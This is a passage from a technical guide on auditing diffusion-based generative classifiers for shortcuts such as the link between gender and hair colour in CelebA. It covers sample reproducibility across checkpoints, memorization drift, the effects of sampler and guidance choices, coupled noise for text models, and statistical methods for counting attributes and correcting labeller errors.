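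Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave the same 10,000 starting noises to different models, used deterministic samplers, and compared the resulting images in pairs. A network built to detect copied pictures turned each image into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists served as the similarity of the images. The reproducibility score is the proportion of pairs with a similarity above 0.6:

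$$\text{RP}=\Pr\left[\mathcal M_{\text{SSCD}}(x_1,x_2)>0.6\right]$$

Here $\mathcal M_{\text{SSCD}}$ is that similarity, named after the copy detector. Among seven models with different architectures and training methods, even the least similar pair scored about 0.7. The least similar pair scored 0.68 on a test that looks stricter, which required pixel values (0–255) to differ by less than 15 on average.

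These are high scores, but a score of 0.7 means three noises in ten did not give matching images. A copy detector may also treat two faces as near-copies when they differ in the one attribute an auditor cares about. Both are reasons to follow many rows of the grid.

Agreement between models does not prove that either has learned anything general, because models can also agree by memorizing the same images. Zhang and colleagues separated these two causes by varying the size of the training set. A large network trained on few images memorizes them, so two such networks turn the same noise into the same picture by reproducing the same training photographs. With more training images the networks agree less, and with many more they generate new pictures and agree again. Zhang and colleagues call the first case the memorization regime and the last the generalization regime. To tell them apart,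 they also calculated how often a sample's similarity to every training image was 0.6 or less.

One of their experiments suggests that models in the generalization regime agree because the distribution of images is enough to recover most of the assignment of noise to images. They generated 50,000 images from a trained model and trained a second model on those images alone. The second model never saw which noise had produced which image, yet the two models' reproducibility score was 0.80.

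A generative classifier needs a class-conditional model, so the results for those models matter most here. Zhang and colleagues trained three such models with different architectures on CIFAR-10 and generated images of all ten classes from each of the 10,000 noises. Different models produced similar images when given the same noise and class. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, but they used a threshold of 0.4 because the images are more complex, so the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores are not directly comparable.

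Class-conditional models and models that use no label produced matching images from the same noise only when the label was the class that the unlabelled model had generated anyway. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect the "blond" and "non-blond" faces from one noise to be the same person with different hair. They may be, since these two classes are much more alike than aeroplanes and dogs, but the evidence for comparing checkpoints under one label is stronger than the evidence for comparing labels.

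Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) reported the same effect in *The Journey, Not the Destination* and called it "seed consistency". Independently trained diffusion models generated nearly indistinguishable CIFAR-10 images from the same random seed. Because their sampler added noise at every step, they fixed the whole noise sequence, not only the initial noise. They also compared several released checkpoints of Stable Diffusion, which is closer to the comparison an auditor would make. Across these checkpoints, images from the same seed were far more alike than images from different seeds, though less alike than on CIFAR-10.

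Georgiev and colleagues removed the training photographs that had most influenced a generated picture, retrained the model, and generated from the same seed again. Because retraining on the full dataset would have given nearly the same picture, they could attribute a large difference to the missing photographs. The same reasoning applies to the checkpoint grid, except that the model changes through further training instead of the removal of data.

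### The shared mean and covariance

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) explain much of this stability with simple statistics. They trained two kinds of network on each of two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 face photographs. The four resulting models generated similar faces from the same noise. These faces were closer to each other than to the nearest training photographs, which rules out memorization as the cause.

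They then replaced the network with the best possible linear denoiser, which can use only the average image $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a record of how each pair of pixels varies together. When sampling starts from very strong noise, its output is approximately

$$x\approx\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}z$$

where $z$ is the starting noise rescaled to unit variance. The formula starts from the average face and moves away from it along the main directions in which faces vary, such as overall brightness or the contrast between face and background. The noise sets how far to move in each direction. Two random halves of a large dataset have almost the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so they give almost the same picture.

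The images predicted by the linear theory already resembled those from the trained networks. Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by splitting a dataset into halves with different means or variances, and models trained on those halves agreed much less. However, the explanation is incomplete. Noise samples whose images lay closer to the linear prediction produced only somewhat more consistent images between halves (correlation 0.24), and the trained networks differed from each other far more than the linear theory predicts.

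The theory also predicts that the least dependable noises are those that push the image far along the directions in which the training images vary most, because models should disagree most on them. For networks trained on 30,000 faces, the predicted and observed disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.33 across 1,000 noises. That is too weak to sort good noises from bad ones, but it does mean that some rows of a grid are more likely to change than others for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. As the dataset grows, models come to agree on the broad layout of a picture before they agree on fine detail, so long hair or a dark background should be easier to follow across models than stubble or an earring.

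Most other generative models lack this stability. Zhang and colleagues tested two VAEs and two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Separately trained versions did not turn the same input into similar images. Wang and colleagues explain this more convincingly than Zhang and colleagues, who took it as a sign that GANs and VAEs capture the data poorly. A GAN or VAE starts from a short random code, and rotating the space of codes leaves the distribution of images unchanged, so even two perfect models could assign the same code to different faces. A diffusion model has less freedom, because the data distribution determines the best prediction at every noise level, and those predictions determine which image each starting noise becomes.

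Autoregressive text models sample at every token, so they have no single starting noise to hold fixed. The checkpoint grid is therefore mainly useful for classifiers built on diffusion models, and the classifier for CivilComments needs a different comparison.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fully trained models. Checkpoints from one run share most of their training, which should help the same noise produce similar samples, but the mapping from noise to faces may still be changing at an unfinished checkpoint. The attributes in the samples can also change during training without a corresponding change in the classifier's use of a shortcut.

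### Early samples with parts that don't fit together

Diffusion models learn local structure before they learn how distant parts of an image fit together. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, studied this with an artificial language whose rules they knew exactly. Each symbol expands into a short string of simpler symbols, which expand in turn, over several levels. The lowest-level rules govern neighbouring symbols, and the highest-level rules govern the whole sequence.

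One study trained models on different numbers of sequences, generated 1,024 new sequences from each model, and checked which rules they obeyed. The models learned the lowest-level rules first. If every symbol has $m$ possible expansions, learning the rules at level $\ell$ takes a number of examples proportional to $m^{\ell+1}$, so each further level needs $m$ times as much data. The order was the same when the model received fresh examples at every step, so longer training has the same effect as more data. Models trained on web text or ImageNet also generated output that stayed coherent over longer distances as training went on.

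A lock of blond hair is local, but the relation between hair colour and jaw shape extends across the face. An early checkpoint may put blond hair on a man's face because it hasn't learned that relation yet. The sample would look like evidence against a gender shortcut when the model just hadn't trained long enough to learn one. Not every shortcut has to appear late, because distant pixels also covary and even a linear model can use that covariance. For example, the model could associate pale hair down both sides of the face with the label quite early.

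Such samples are usually easy to recognize. The skin and hair look convincing up close, but the eyes don't match, a beard covers half the chin, or the hairline doesn't fit the head. The auditor should mark the attribute in these images as undecidable and begin the comparison at the first checkpoint where nearly all the faces are clear. This leaves a gap in the audit, since Li and colleagues' classifier was already 90% accurate while its sample still had artefacts. Only tests on real photographs can show what the classifier is doing during that period.

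### Unusual combinations that appear and disappear

Some checkpoints generate clear images of feature combinations that are absent from the training data. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, looked for such checkpoints because they wanted to train other classifiers on images that break a shortcut. They selected training images in which the features were perfectly correlated, so that a given shape, for example, always had the same colour. They did this with a set of 34,998 coloured shapes and two much smaller sets of faces, one from CelebA.

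The diffusion models still generated new combinations, such as hearts in colours that no heart had in the training set. To count them, Scimeca and colleagues trained a nearly perfect classifier on the complete set of shapes, which includes every combination, and applied it to samples from many stages of training. They describe three intervals:

- In the "burn-in" interval, new combinations are frequent, but the pictures don't yet resemble the data.
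- In the "originative" interval, there are fewer new combinations, and the pictures are much closer to the data.
- In the "exact" interval, the model reproduces the data almost perfectly and new combinations become rare.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' figure, where the unusual combination appeared at the end of training, but the training data can explain the difference. Scimeca and colleagues' data contained no exceptions, so a more accurate model generates fewer of them. CelebA contains some blond men, so a more accurate model should generate men in about 6% of its blond samples, and it may approach that percentage from above or below. A change in how often blond men appear may therefore only mean that the model is matching its training data more closely.

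An auditor can't find the originative interval by counting epochs (passes through the training data). Scimeca and colleagues obtained their most useful samples after 100 epochs for the shapes and after 800 and 1,200 for the two sets of faces. They measured the frequency of new combinations for the shapes but only showed examples for the faces, so the three intervals are less certain for the faces.

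In a grid, the effect would look like a well-formed face with a rare combination of attributes that lasts for a few columns and then turns into a common one. One row is weak evidence, so the auditor should plot how often the combination appears across all the noises and mark its share of the training data with a horizontal line. If the curve rises above the line and then falls back, the model went through a stage of imprecise learning. Picking a checkpoint because its samples look the least stereotyped would be a mistake, since it may just have learned the data less well. The auditor should judge the checkpoint that will go into use and treat the earlier ones as background.

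### Late samples that drift towards training photographs

Late in training, a model can start to favour images that resemble particular training examples, even while its loss on unseen images is still falling. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues demonstrated this in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), using small greyscale faces from CelebA. They trained models on separate sets of 1,024 faces and generated images from the same noise throughout training. If the models were learning only what faces have in common, their images should have become more and more alike.

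As training progressed, the average distance between the pictures two models generated from the same noise first fell to a minimum, where the faces were almost the same. The distance then grew again, well before the test loss reached its minimum. When the test loss was lowest, the faces could differ substantially, and some had features close to those of the nearest photograph in their own model's training set.

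A standard test for copying did not detect this. The test counts a sample as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. On average, fewer than one sample in a thousand met that condition at any checkpoint. The models reused features from the training photographs without reproducing whole photographs.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues found the cause using artificial data, for which they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly. A model first learns the coarse features it could get from any sample of the data. It then learns details that its training examples don't fully determine, filling them in from the examples it has. This still improves its predictions on average, so the test loss keeps falling. The effect lasted longer with 5,000 training sequences than with 12,000, and was negligible with 70,000.

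CelebA's full training set has 162,770 photographs, so a classifier trained on all of them should be much less affected overall. But the set includes only 1,387 blond men, not many more than the 1,024 faces in these experiments. It is an open question whether a small group inside a large dataset can produce the same drift, and the answer affects how to interpret the last sample in Li and colleagues' figure. A blond man who appears at the final checkpoint might show that the model has learned how blond men vary, or his face might come from one or two photographs. In the second case, the sample would be poor evidence that the classifier will handle other blond men well.

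The loss curve does not show this drift, whereas ordinary overfitting, as on Waterbirds, makes the validation loss rise. Stopping at the lowest loss or highest accuracy can select a checkpoint that has already begun to drift.

The auditor can see a row settle on one face and then change again late in training, often taking on the pose, background or hairstyle of a particular photograph. To check for copying, the auditor can place beside each late sample the nearest training photographs and the nearest ones from an equally large set the model never saw. Wang and colleagues used this comparison on another collection of faces. With 1,000 or fewer training images, samples were much closer to the training set than to the unseen set, and with 3,000 or more there was no clear difference. Those numbers depend on network size and image resolution, so they don't carry over directly to CelebA. For blond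 men, the auditor should run the comparison within that group, because an average over all faces would hide a problem in 1% of them.

Searching for the nearest photographs can miss a resemblance that isn't visible in the pixels, such as the same person seen from another angle. A stronger check is to split the training data in half, train a model on each half, and generate images from the same noise with both. This requires two more training runs, each taking about three days on a single graphics processor for a model like Li and colleagues', and each model trains on only half as many blond men. CelebA also contains many photographs of the same celebrities, so all the pictures of one person have to go in the same half. If both models then turn the same noise into a blond man, he is unlikely to be a copy of a particular person.

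## Choosing the sampler, the guidance strength and the random draws

The same trained model can look more or less biased depending on how an auditor samples from it. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How I Met Your Bias* by changing only the sampling settings and counting how many images followed the usual correlation. In CelebA, those would be the blond women and non-blond men.

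Roos and colleagues studied three main cases. They trained small diffusion models on two datasets, Biased MNIST and BFFHQ. Biased MNIST contains handwritten digits, and each digit usually has its own background colour. BFFHQ contains faces, and most of the young people are women while most of the old people are men. The third case was Stable Diffusion 2.1, prompted for a portrait photo of a lawyer. A program read the digits' background colours from the pixels. For the faces, a face detector first removed images without a clearly visible face, and then LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, classified whether each person was male.

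### How guidance changes the attribute rates

On a two-digit version of Biased MNIST and on BFFHQ, stronger guidance made more of the generated images follow the correlation. Their share could fall below the training share with weak guidance and few steps, and rise above it with strong guidance. For BFFHQ, only the direction of guidance's effect is usable, because the paper gives the training share as 95% in some places and 99.5% in others. A generated share of 97% would be above the first figure but below the second.

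*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) uses guided sampling to generate images that follow the correlation. But guidance can hide a shortcut as well as exaggerate it. On the ten-digit version of Biased MNIST, strong guidance reinforced the colours of digits 0 to 5, weakened those of 6 to 8, and removed the grey behind the 9s. Roos and colleagues attribute this to guidance pushing samples away from the average of all the classes, since the average of the ten colours is close to grey.

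The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for CelebA. Under the guidance formula given earlier, the samples aim at a distribution proportional to

$$p(x\mid y)\left(\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}$$

where $p(x)$ covers the faces of both classes, 41.9% of them men. If gender were the only feature, $w=1$ would cut men from 5.7% to 0.5% of the blond samples and raise them from 48.3% to 54.7% of the non-blond ones. The attribute gap would grow from 42.6 to 54.2 points with no change in the network. Men would also become the majority of non-blond samples, although they are a minority of non-blond training images. A real guided sampler only approximates this distribution, so the exact figures would differ.

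Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate the bias of the unguided model from the change that guidance adds. Only the unguided model's bias matters for the classifier. They trained a class-conditional model on red and green digits, with the share of red rising from 20% to 80% across the ten classes. Without guidance, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about 2 percentage points. Guidance widened this gap, and about two thirds of the shift came between the two lowest settings, so even light guidance does not avoid the problem.

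Kim and colleagues also worked with CelebA, where the share of women among "blond hair" samples varied by 39.2 points across guidance scales. That figure probably overstates the effect of guidance on a class-conditional model. Their network takes no label, and a separate classifier steers it towards blond hair, so at scale 0 it generates faces with any hair colour. Women make up 58.1% of all training faces and 94.3% of blond ones, so the shift from all faces to blond faces could alone account for about 36 points.

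### The number of steps and fresh noise

In Stable Diffusion, the number of steps affected the gender balance of generated images even under deterministic sampling. As Roos and colleagues increased the DDIM steps from 6 to 250, the share of lawyers who were men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. Each measurement used at least 673 images, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The share of men kept rising after a separate score of picture quality had levelled off, which suggests that the rise wasn't only due to LLaVA misjudging poor pictures at low step counts.

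An auditor judging by eye would probably have chosen too few steps and underestimated the bias. Roos and colleagues argue that a model's learned distribution is close to the one that a very large number of steps would produce, because the sampler needs that many to solve the denoising equation almost exactly.

On Biased MNIST, by contrast, the step count made almost no difference with three different samplers as long as sampling was deterministic. It mattered only when the sampler also added fresh noise during sampling. In one experiment with added noise, the share of digits with their usual colour rose from 46% to 74% with more steps, while the quality of the digits hardly changed. The paper gives the training share as 99.5%. If that figure is right, even the highest result was far below the share in the training data. The models differ in size, training images and type of label, so it isn't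 clear why the step count affects deterministic sampling in Stable Diffusion but not here.

Roos and colleagues expected fresh noise to produce more rare combinations, but it produced fewer. Their explanation is that most unfinished images are heading for a common combination, so an image that fresh noise diverts will probably end up with one. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose 90% of unfinished digits are heading for the usual colour. If fresh noise diverts 1% of those and 9% of the rest, 0.9% of all digits switch in each direction, and the shares stay the same.

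A perfect model would keep that balance. Bozorgnia (2026) explains in *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* that deterministic and stochastic samplers both follow the correct distribution at every noise level if the network's predictions are exact. The shift in Biased MNIST must therefore come from prediction errors, overly coarse steps, or both.

Bozorgnia also proves that when the data fall into separate groups, the starting noises that a deterministic sampler maps to a group have exactly that group's probability. With a perfect model of CelebA, 5.7% of starting noises would produce a man when the label is "blond". Real faces don't form such clean groups and no trained network is exact, but the result supports deterministic sampling for audits because it shows that the sampler doesn't inherently overproduce common combinations.

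### When the attribute becomes fixed

Fresh noise changes an attribute only during part of the sampling run. In the Biased MNIST experiments, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 80 to 0. Fresh noise added between 80 and 40, or between 5 and 0, had almost no effect on the colours, so the sensitive range is from 40 to 5. In a series of unfinished images, the final colour became recognizable at about 15. In the notation used earlier, the sensitive range corresponds to $\bar\alpha_t$ between about 0.0006 and 0.04. On a common schedule with 1,000 noise levels, that is roughly from $t=860$ down to $t=560$.

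Above the range, the colour is still undecided, so fresh noise only replaces one undecided image with another. Below the range, only fine detail remains undecided. Bozorgnia gives a bound for this lower region, assuming exact predictions and a stochastic sampler. If an unfinished image has a 95% chance of ending in a particular group, there is at least a 90% chance that this group remains the most likely outcome for the rest of the run.

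The range also helps to explain how a picture can look finished when the sampler has used too few steps to get the attribute rates right. With ten evenly spaced steps over 1,000 noise levels, only three fall between 860 and 560, compared with 15 when there are 50 steps. Coarse steps in this range can change the colour or the gender, and later steps then produce a convincing picture either way.

Gender may not have the same range as background colour. Roos and colleagues did not repeat the test on other data, and *Critical windows* (2024) notes that earlier experiments used different models, definitions of a feature and methods of detecting it. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that errors in a network's predictions can shift the noise level at which a sample commits, and that commitment also depends on the sampler and its schedule. The range may therefore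 differ between checkpoints.

Bozorgnia describes a way to find this range, from earlier work by Biroli and colleagues. The auditor stops sampling partway, makes two copies of the unfinished image, and finishes each with its own fresh noise. Two copies of a non-blond face would show the same gender about 50% of the time if made at the start of sampling, and always if made at the end. The range is the part of sampling over which agreement rises. For blond faces, agreement would start at 89% because nearly all of them are women, so the rise would be harder to see.

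### Settings for an audit

The auditor should generate the samples without guidance, because Li and colleagues score images without it. No guidance means $w=0$ in the formula given earlier, but a scale of 1 in Kim and colleagues' convention. Unguided faces may look rougher, but adding guidance would change the attribute rates that the auditor wants to measure.

For their figure with the blond man, Li and colleagues mention deterministic DDIM but give neither the guidance strength nor the number of steps. Guidance would normally make a blond man less likely to appear, so the image would be a little more informative if they used it. Too few steps might make one more likely, as they did with the female lawyers.

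The sampler should be deterministic, as in the checkpoint grid. To choose the number of steps, the auditor can double it and check whether the attribute rates change. For example, the auditor can generate faces from the same noises with 50 steps and then 100, and count how many change gender in each direction. If 8 faces in 1,000 change from women to men and 7 from men to women, the rate has moved by only 0.1 points. If 20 change one way and 2 the other, 50 steps are too few. The auditor should run the test at both an early checkpoint and the final one, because they may need different numbers of steps.

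The larger step count should then apply at every checkpoint, like all the other settings. In Stable Diffusion, changing only the step count moved the share of men by 3.8 points, which could easily be mistaken for a change in the model.

As a further check, the auditor can run a stochastic sampler with many steps on the final checkpoint. With a perfect model, the two samplers would give the same rates apart from random variation. If the rates clearly differ even with many steps, the network's predictions don't correspond to one consistent distribution, and the auditor should report both rates.

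Many training programs keep a running average of the network's weights because the averaged weights tend to produce better images. The auditor should use them only if the deployed classifier does. The average lags behind the current weights. With a typical decay of 0.9999 per training step, it covers roughly the last 10,000 steps, so early averaged checkpoints partly reflect a much less trained model.

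### Corrections that change the samples but not the classifier

Some methods for making samples fairer don't change the classifier. Kim and colleagues' method, StayFair, changes only the guidance step, so a generative classifier that used the same network would keep its old scores, and any shortcut in them, even though the guided samples were more balanced. An audit based on those samples could miss the shortcut.

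The doubly robust correction that Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, propose does not have this problem. It fine-tunes the network that predicts the noise, so the samples and any class scores from that network change together. During fine-tuning, the network learns to predict a corrected target instead of the true noise $\epsilon$:

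$$\tilde\epsilon=\hat\epsilon+\eta\,\hat w\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon),\qquad \hat w=\frac{P(\text{label})}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{attribute})}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the original network's prediction and $\eta$ is a step size. The weight $\hat w$ is large for combinations that are rarer than they would be if the label and the attribute were independent. In CelebA, it would be about 7.3 for blond men and 0.87 for non-blond men. Sakurai and Yamanishi cap the weight at 1.9 to satisfy a condition that guarantees lower error, so the weight for blond men would drop from about 7.3 to 1.9.

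The correction creates another difficulty for an auditor, because the network takes the attribute as an input alongside the label. Whoever draws the samples decides how many blond men to request, so counting them afterwards mostly measures the request. To classify a photograph without a gender tag, the classifier would have to combine the two possibilities:

$$p(x\mid y)=\sum_{a}p(x\mid y,a)\,p(a\mid y)$$

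If $p(a\mid y)$ came from the training data, it would reintroduce the link between gender and hair colour. Giving men and women equal weight in both classes would remove the link from this part of the calculation. The auditor has to find out which proportions the classifier uses and draw the samples to match.

Sakurai and Yamanishi tested the method on artificial data, tabular data and numerical representations of comments. They didn't test it on images or use the corrected network as a generative classifier, so the method's effect on class scores is inferred from how it works. The auditor should sample from the same network that does the scoring. If a developer fine-tunes a copy but deploys the original, fair samples from the copy give no information about the deployed classifier.

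### Fixing the random draws in text

With a language model, an auditor has to fix a whole sequence of random draws instead of one starting noise. The Gumbel-max trick, which McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use to revise student essays, makes this possible. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number $g_v$ from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

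$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_v\,(\log p_v+g_v)$$

The trick picks each token with exactly its original probability $p_v$, so it doesn't change what the model tends to write. But it lets the program store the random numbers and reuse them with another checkpoint or class token. The example below uses invented probabilities and a vocabulary of three words.

| Word | Stored noise | Probability after "non-toxic" | Total | Probability after "toxic" | Total |
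|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.2 | −0.51 |
| you | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0.7 | −0.16 |
| they | −0.3 | 0.3 | −1.50 | 0.1 | −2.60 |

The model generates "the" after the "non-toxic" token and "you" after the "toxic" one. Both cases use the same noise, so the difference comes entirely from the class token.

The comparison becomes much weaker after this first difference, because each later token depends on preceding text that now differs between the two comments. The stored noise still favours the same tokens at the same positions, but those tokens may no longer fit the sentence. If two checkpoints agree on 98% of tokens when the preceding text is identical, their 100-token comments will match in full only 13% of the time. Changing the class token would probably make the texts diverge sooner, because it can affect every prediction from the first token onwards.

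Texts can differ a lot even when they are generated with the same random numbers. McNichols and colleagues worked out random numbers that would have led the model to write a student's original essay, then reused them with instructions to write a version with a different score. The instructions included the original, yet the average similarity between the two versions was only 0.39 on one dataset and 0.48 on the other, where 1 means identical. Some of the difference was intentional, since the task was to change the quality of the writing.

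Shared noise can still make comparisons of attribute rates more precise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used it to compare language models on benchmark questions. Let $A$ and $B$ be two models' results with shared noise, and let $B'$ be the second model's result with its own noise. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B')=\mathrm{Var}(A-B)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

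If the models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws, the covariance is positive and the difference between their scores varies less. Sharing the noise let Corvelo Benz and colleagues use up to 75% fewer samples for very similar models, but it made essentially no difference for very dissimilar ones. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run should be closer to the very similar models, and they already share a vocabulary, which the method requires. An auditor can share the noise by reusing the random seed, provided both runs use the random numbers in the same order.

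The other sampling settings should also match the classifier. Many text generators sharpen the probabilities with a low "temperature" or exclude unlikely tokens. The classifier's score uses the original probabilities of all tokens, so the auditor should set the temperature to 1 and exclude no tokens.

Work by Chatzi and colleagues (2025) may come closest to an audit. McNichols and colleagues cite it for using Gumbel noise to analyse bias in language models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared general-purpose models, and neither they nor McNichols and colleagues checked a generative text classifier for shortcuts. Li and colleagues show no comments generated by their CivilComments classifier, so it is unclear how many an auditor would need to generate to detect a shortcut in it.

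## Counting attributes in the samples

Once the sampler settings are fixed, an auditor can count attributes in the samples rather than judge the grid by eye. For example, the auditor might count the men among 1,000 "blond" samples, then compare that number with the same count for the training photographs, the "non-blond" samples or samples from another checkpoint.

### Attribute rates and the attribute gap

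The attribute rate is the share of a class's samples that show an attribute. With $N$ samples $x_1^y,\dots,x_N^y$ for the label $y$, it is

$$\hat r_y=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x_i^y)$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 if the attribute labeller decides that image $x$ shows the attribute, and 0 if not. For men in CelebA, the attribute gap is the non-blond rate minus the blond rate, which comes to 42.6 points in the training photographs.

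If the gap in the samples is the same as in the training data, the model has copied the link between gender and hair colour. A larger gap means the model has exaggerated the link, and a smaller gap means the model has weakened it. This comparison does not show how much the classifier relies on gender.

Roos and colleagues instead report the share of samples that follow the usual correlation, averaged over the classes. For CelebA this would be 71.3%, the average of 94.3% (women among the blond) and 48.3% (men among the non-blond). With two classes and a yes-or-no attribute, this average equals $(1+\text{gap})/2$, so it gives the same information as the gap.

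Either summary can hide a large change in the rarer rate. Suppose men fall from 5.7% to 2.7% of the blond samples while the non-blond rate stays the same. The gap grows by only 3 points, to 45.6, but men go from being 8.4 times as likely among non-blond samples as among blond ones to about 18 times as likely. Bayes' rule uses such ratios. It is safer to report both rates along with the gap.

The result also depends on which reference photographs are used. The shares below come from the group counts in *ExMap*, and the gaps were calculated from the unrounded shares.

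| CelebA split | Men among blond (%) | Men among non-blond (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.7 | 48.3 | 42.6 |
| Validation | 6.0 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| Test | 6.8 | 43.5 | 36.8 |

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) explains that the official split puts all of a person's photographs in the same set, with about 8,000 celebrities in the training set and 1,000 in each of the others. *ExMap* describes the splits as probably random, but the test photographs differ from the others by far more than chance would explain. The right reference is the set of photographs the model was trained on, because a model that had copied them perfectly would seem to exaggerate the link by almost 6 points if an auditor compared it with the test set.

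The auditor should also record visible hair colour. An image of a brown-haired man among the "blond" samples suggests that the model hasn't fully learned the label. It still belongs in the count, because $p(x\mid\text{blond})$ covers everything the model generates for that label, but a table of gender against visible hair colour would show how many of the men are actually blond.

### How many samples to draw

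A small grid can contain no blond men by chance. If the model generates them at the training rate, the chance that 50 samples include none is $(1-0.057)^{50}$, or about 5%.

The table gives the standard error (the typical size of the random error) when the true rates are those of the training set.

| Samples per class | Men among blond (points) | Men among non-blond (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
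| 50 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the margin of error on the gap is 3.4 points with 1,000 samples per class. That is small enough to distinguish a faithfully copied gap from the 54-point gap that moderate guidance might produce, but too large to detect a shift of one or two points.

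The symmetric interval is a poor approximation for rare attributes. Roos and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and tends to be wider than necessary. The interval is 0% to 7.1% for no men in 50 samples, and 4.3% to 7.3% for 57 men in 1,000.

Most of the uncertainty in the gap between the two rates comes from the non-blond class, where the rate is near 50%. The blond class contributes most of the uncertainty in the ratio, because an error of 0.7 points is 13% of its 5.7% rate. An auditor who cares about the ratio should draw most of the samples from the class in which the attribute is rare.

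Using the same noises for both labels makes the estimate of the gap only slightly more precise. The random errors partly cancel if a noise that produces a man for one label tends to produce a man for the other. But even if every noise that gave a blond man also gave a non-blond man, the standard error of the gap at 1,000 samples would fall only from 1.7 to 1.6 points. Sharing noises is far more useful for comparing successive checkpoints under one label, because their samples agree much more closely.

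### Comparing two checkpoints on the same noises

Suppose an auditor generates "blond" faces from the same 1,000 noises at checkpoints A and B, with this result:

| | Man at B | Woman at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Man at A** | 54 | 3 |
| **Woman at A** | 12 | 931 |

The rate rose from 5.7% to 6.6%. If the two sets of samples were unrelated, the 0.9-point difference would have a standard error of 1.1 points and would not be statistically significant ($p\approx0.40$).

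But 985 of the noises gave the same gender both times, so only the other 15 carry information about a change. If the model had no tendency to change in either direction, each of the 15 would be like a toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{15}{k}\frac{1}{2^{15}}=\frac{1152}{32768}\approx0.035$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The pairing cuts the standard error of the difference from 1.1 points to 0.4, a reduction that would take about eight times as many samples without pairing.

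The auditor should look at the 15 pairs of images before believing the result. The labeller can give different labels to a face near the border between two categories even when the face hasn't visibly changed, and three or four such cases would invalidate the finding. Whoever checks the images shouldn't know which checkpoint each one came from.

Choosing the two checkpoints in advance also matters, for example the first one with clear faces and the one that will be used. Twenty checkpoints give 19 successive pairs to test. If nothing were changing and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one pair gave a $p$-value of 0.035 or less could be as high as 49%.

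Even a sound result applies only to this training run. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a model on CelebA with three random seeds. The attribute rates followed different curves during training, but generally converged to the same values. A temporary rise in blond men may therefore not recur in another run.

### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

People can label a few hundred images, but most large counts rely on a labelling network, and its mistakes distort rare attributes most. Suppose the labeller recognizes 98% of men (its sensitivity) and calls 2% of women men (its false-positive rate). If 5.7% of the blond samples are men, the labeller will report

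$$0.98\times5.7\%+0.02\times94.3\%=7.5\%$$

These error rates are realistic. The gender labeller that Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained on CelebA correctly identified 98.4% of the men in the validation photographs. Its precision and accuracy imply that it labelled about 1.6% of the women as men.

Writing $p$ for the observed rate, $s$ for the sensitivity and $f$ for the false-positive rate, an auditor can recover the true rate $\theta$ by solving the same equation backwards:

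$$p=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, $(7.5\%-2\%)/0.96$ gives back 5.7%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

Labelling errors distort the gap between the classes less than they distort the rates themselves. If the labeller is equally accurate in both classes, the false positives cancel and the gap shrinks only by the factor $s-f$, from 42.6 to 40.9 points. The ratio between the rates falls from 8.4 to 6.5.

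Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested the correction against human labels. They generated faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on a high-resolution version of CelebA, and paid crowd workers to label about 9,000 of them. By the human labels, 64.2% of the faces were women's. With a labelling network whose average accuracy was 97%, the raw estimate was 61.0% and the corrected estimate was 63.8%. Across four labelling networks, the raw estimates ranged from 53.2% to 61.0% and the corrected ones only from 63.4% to 63.8%. Some improvements that earlier papers had reported for fairer generators were smaller than the errors in these raw estimates.

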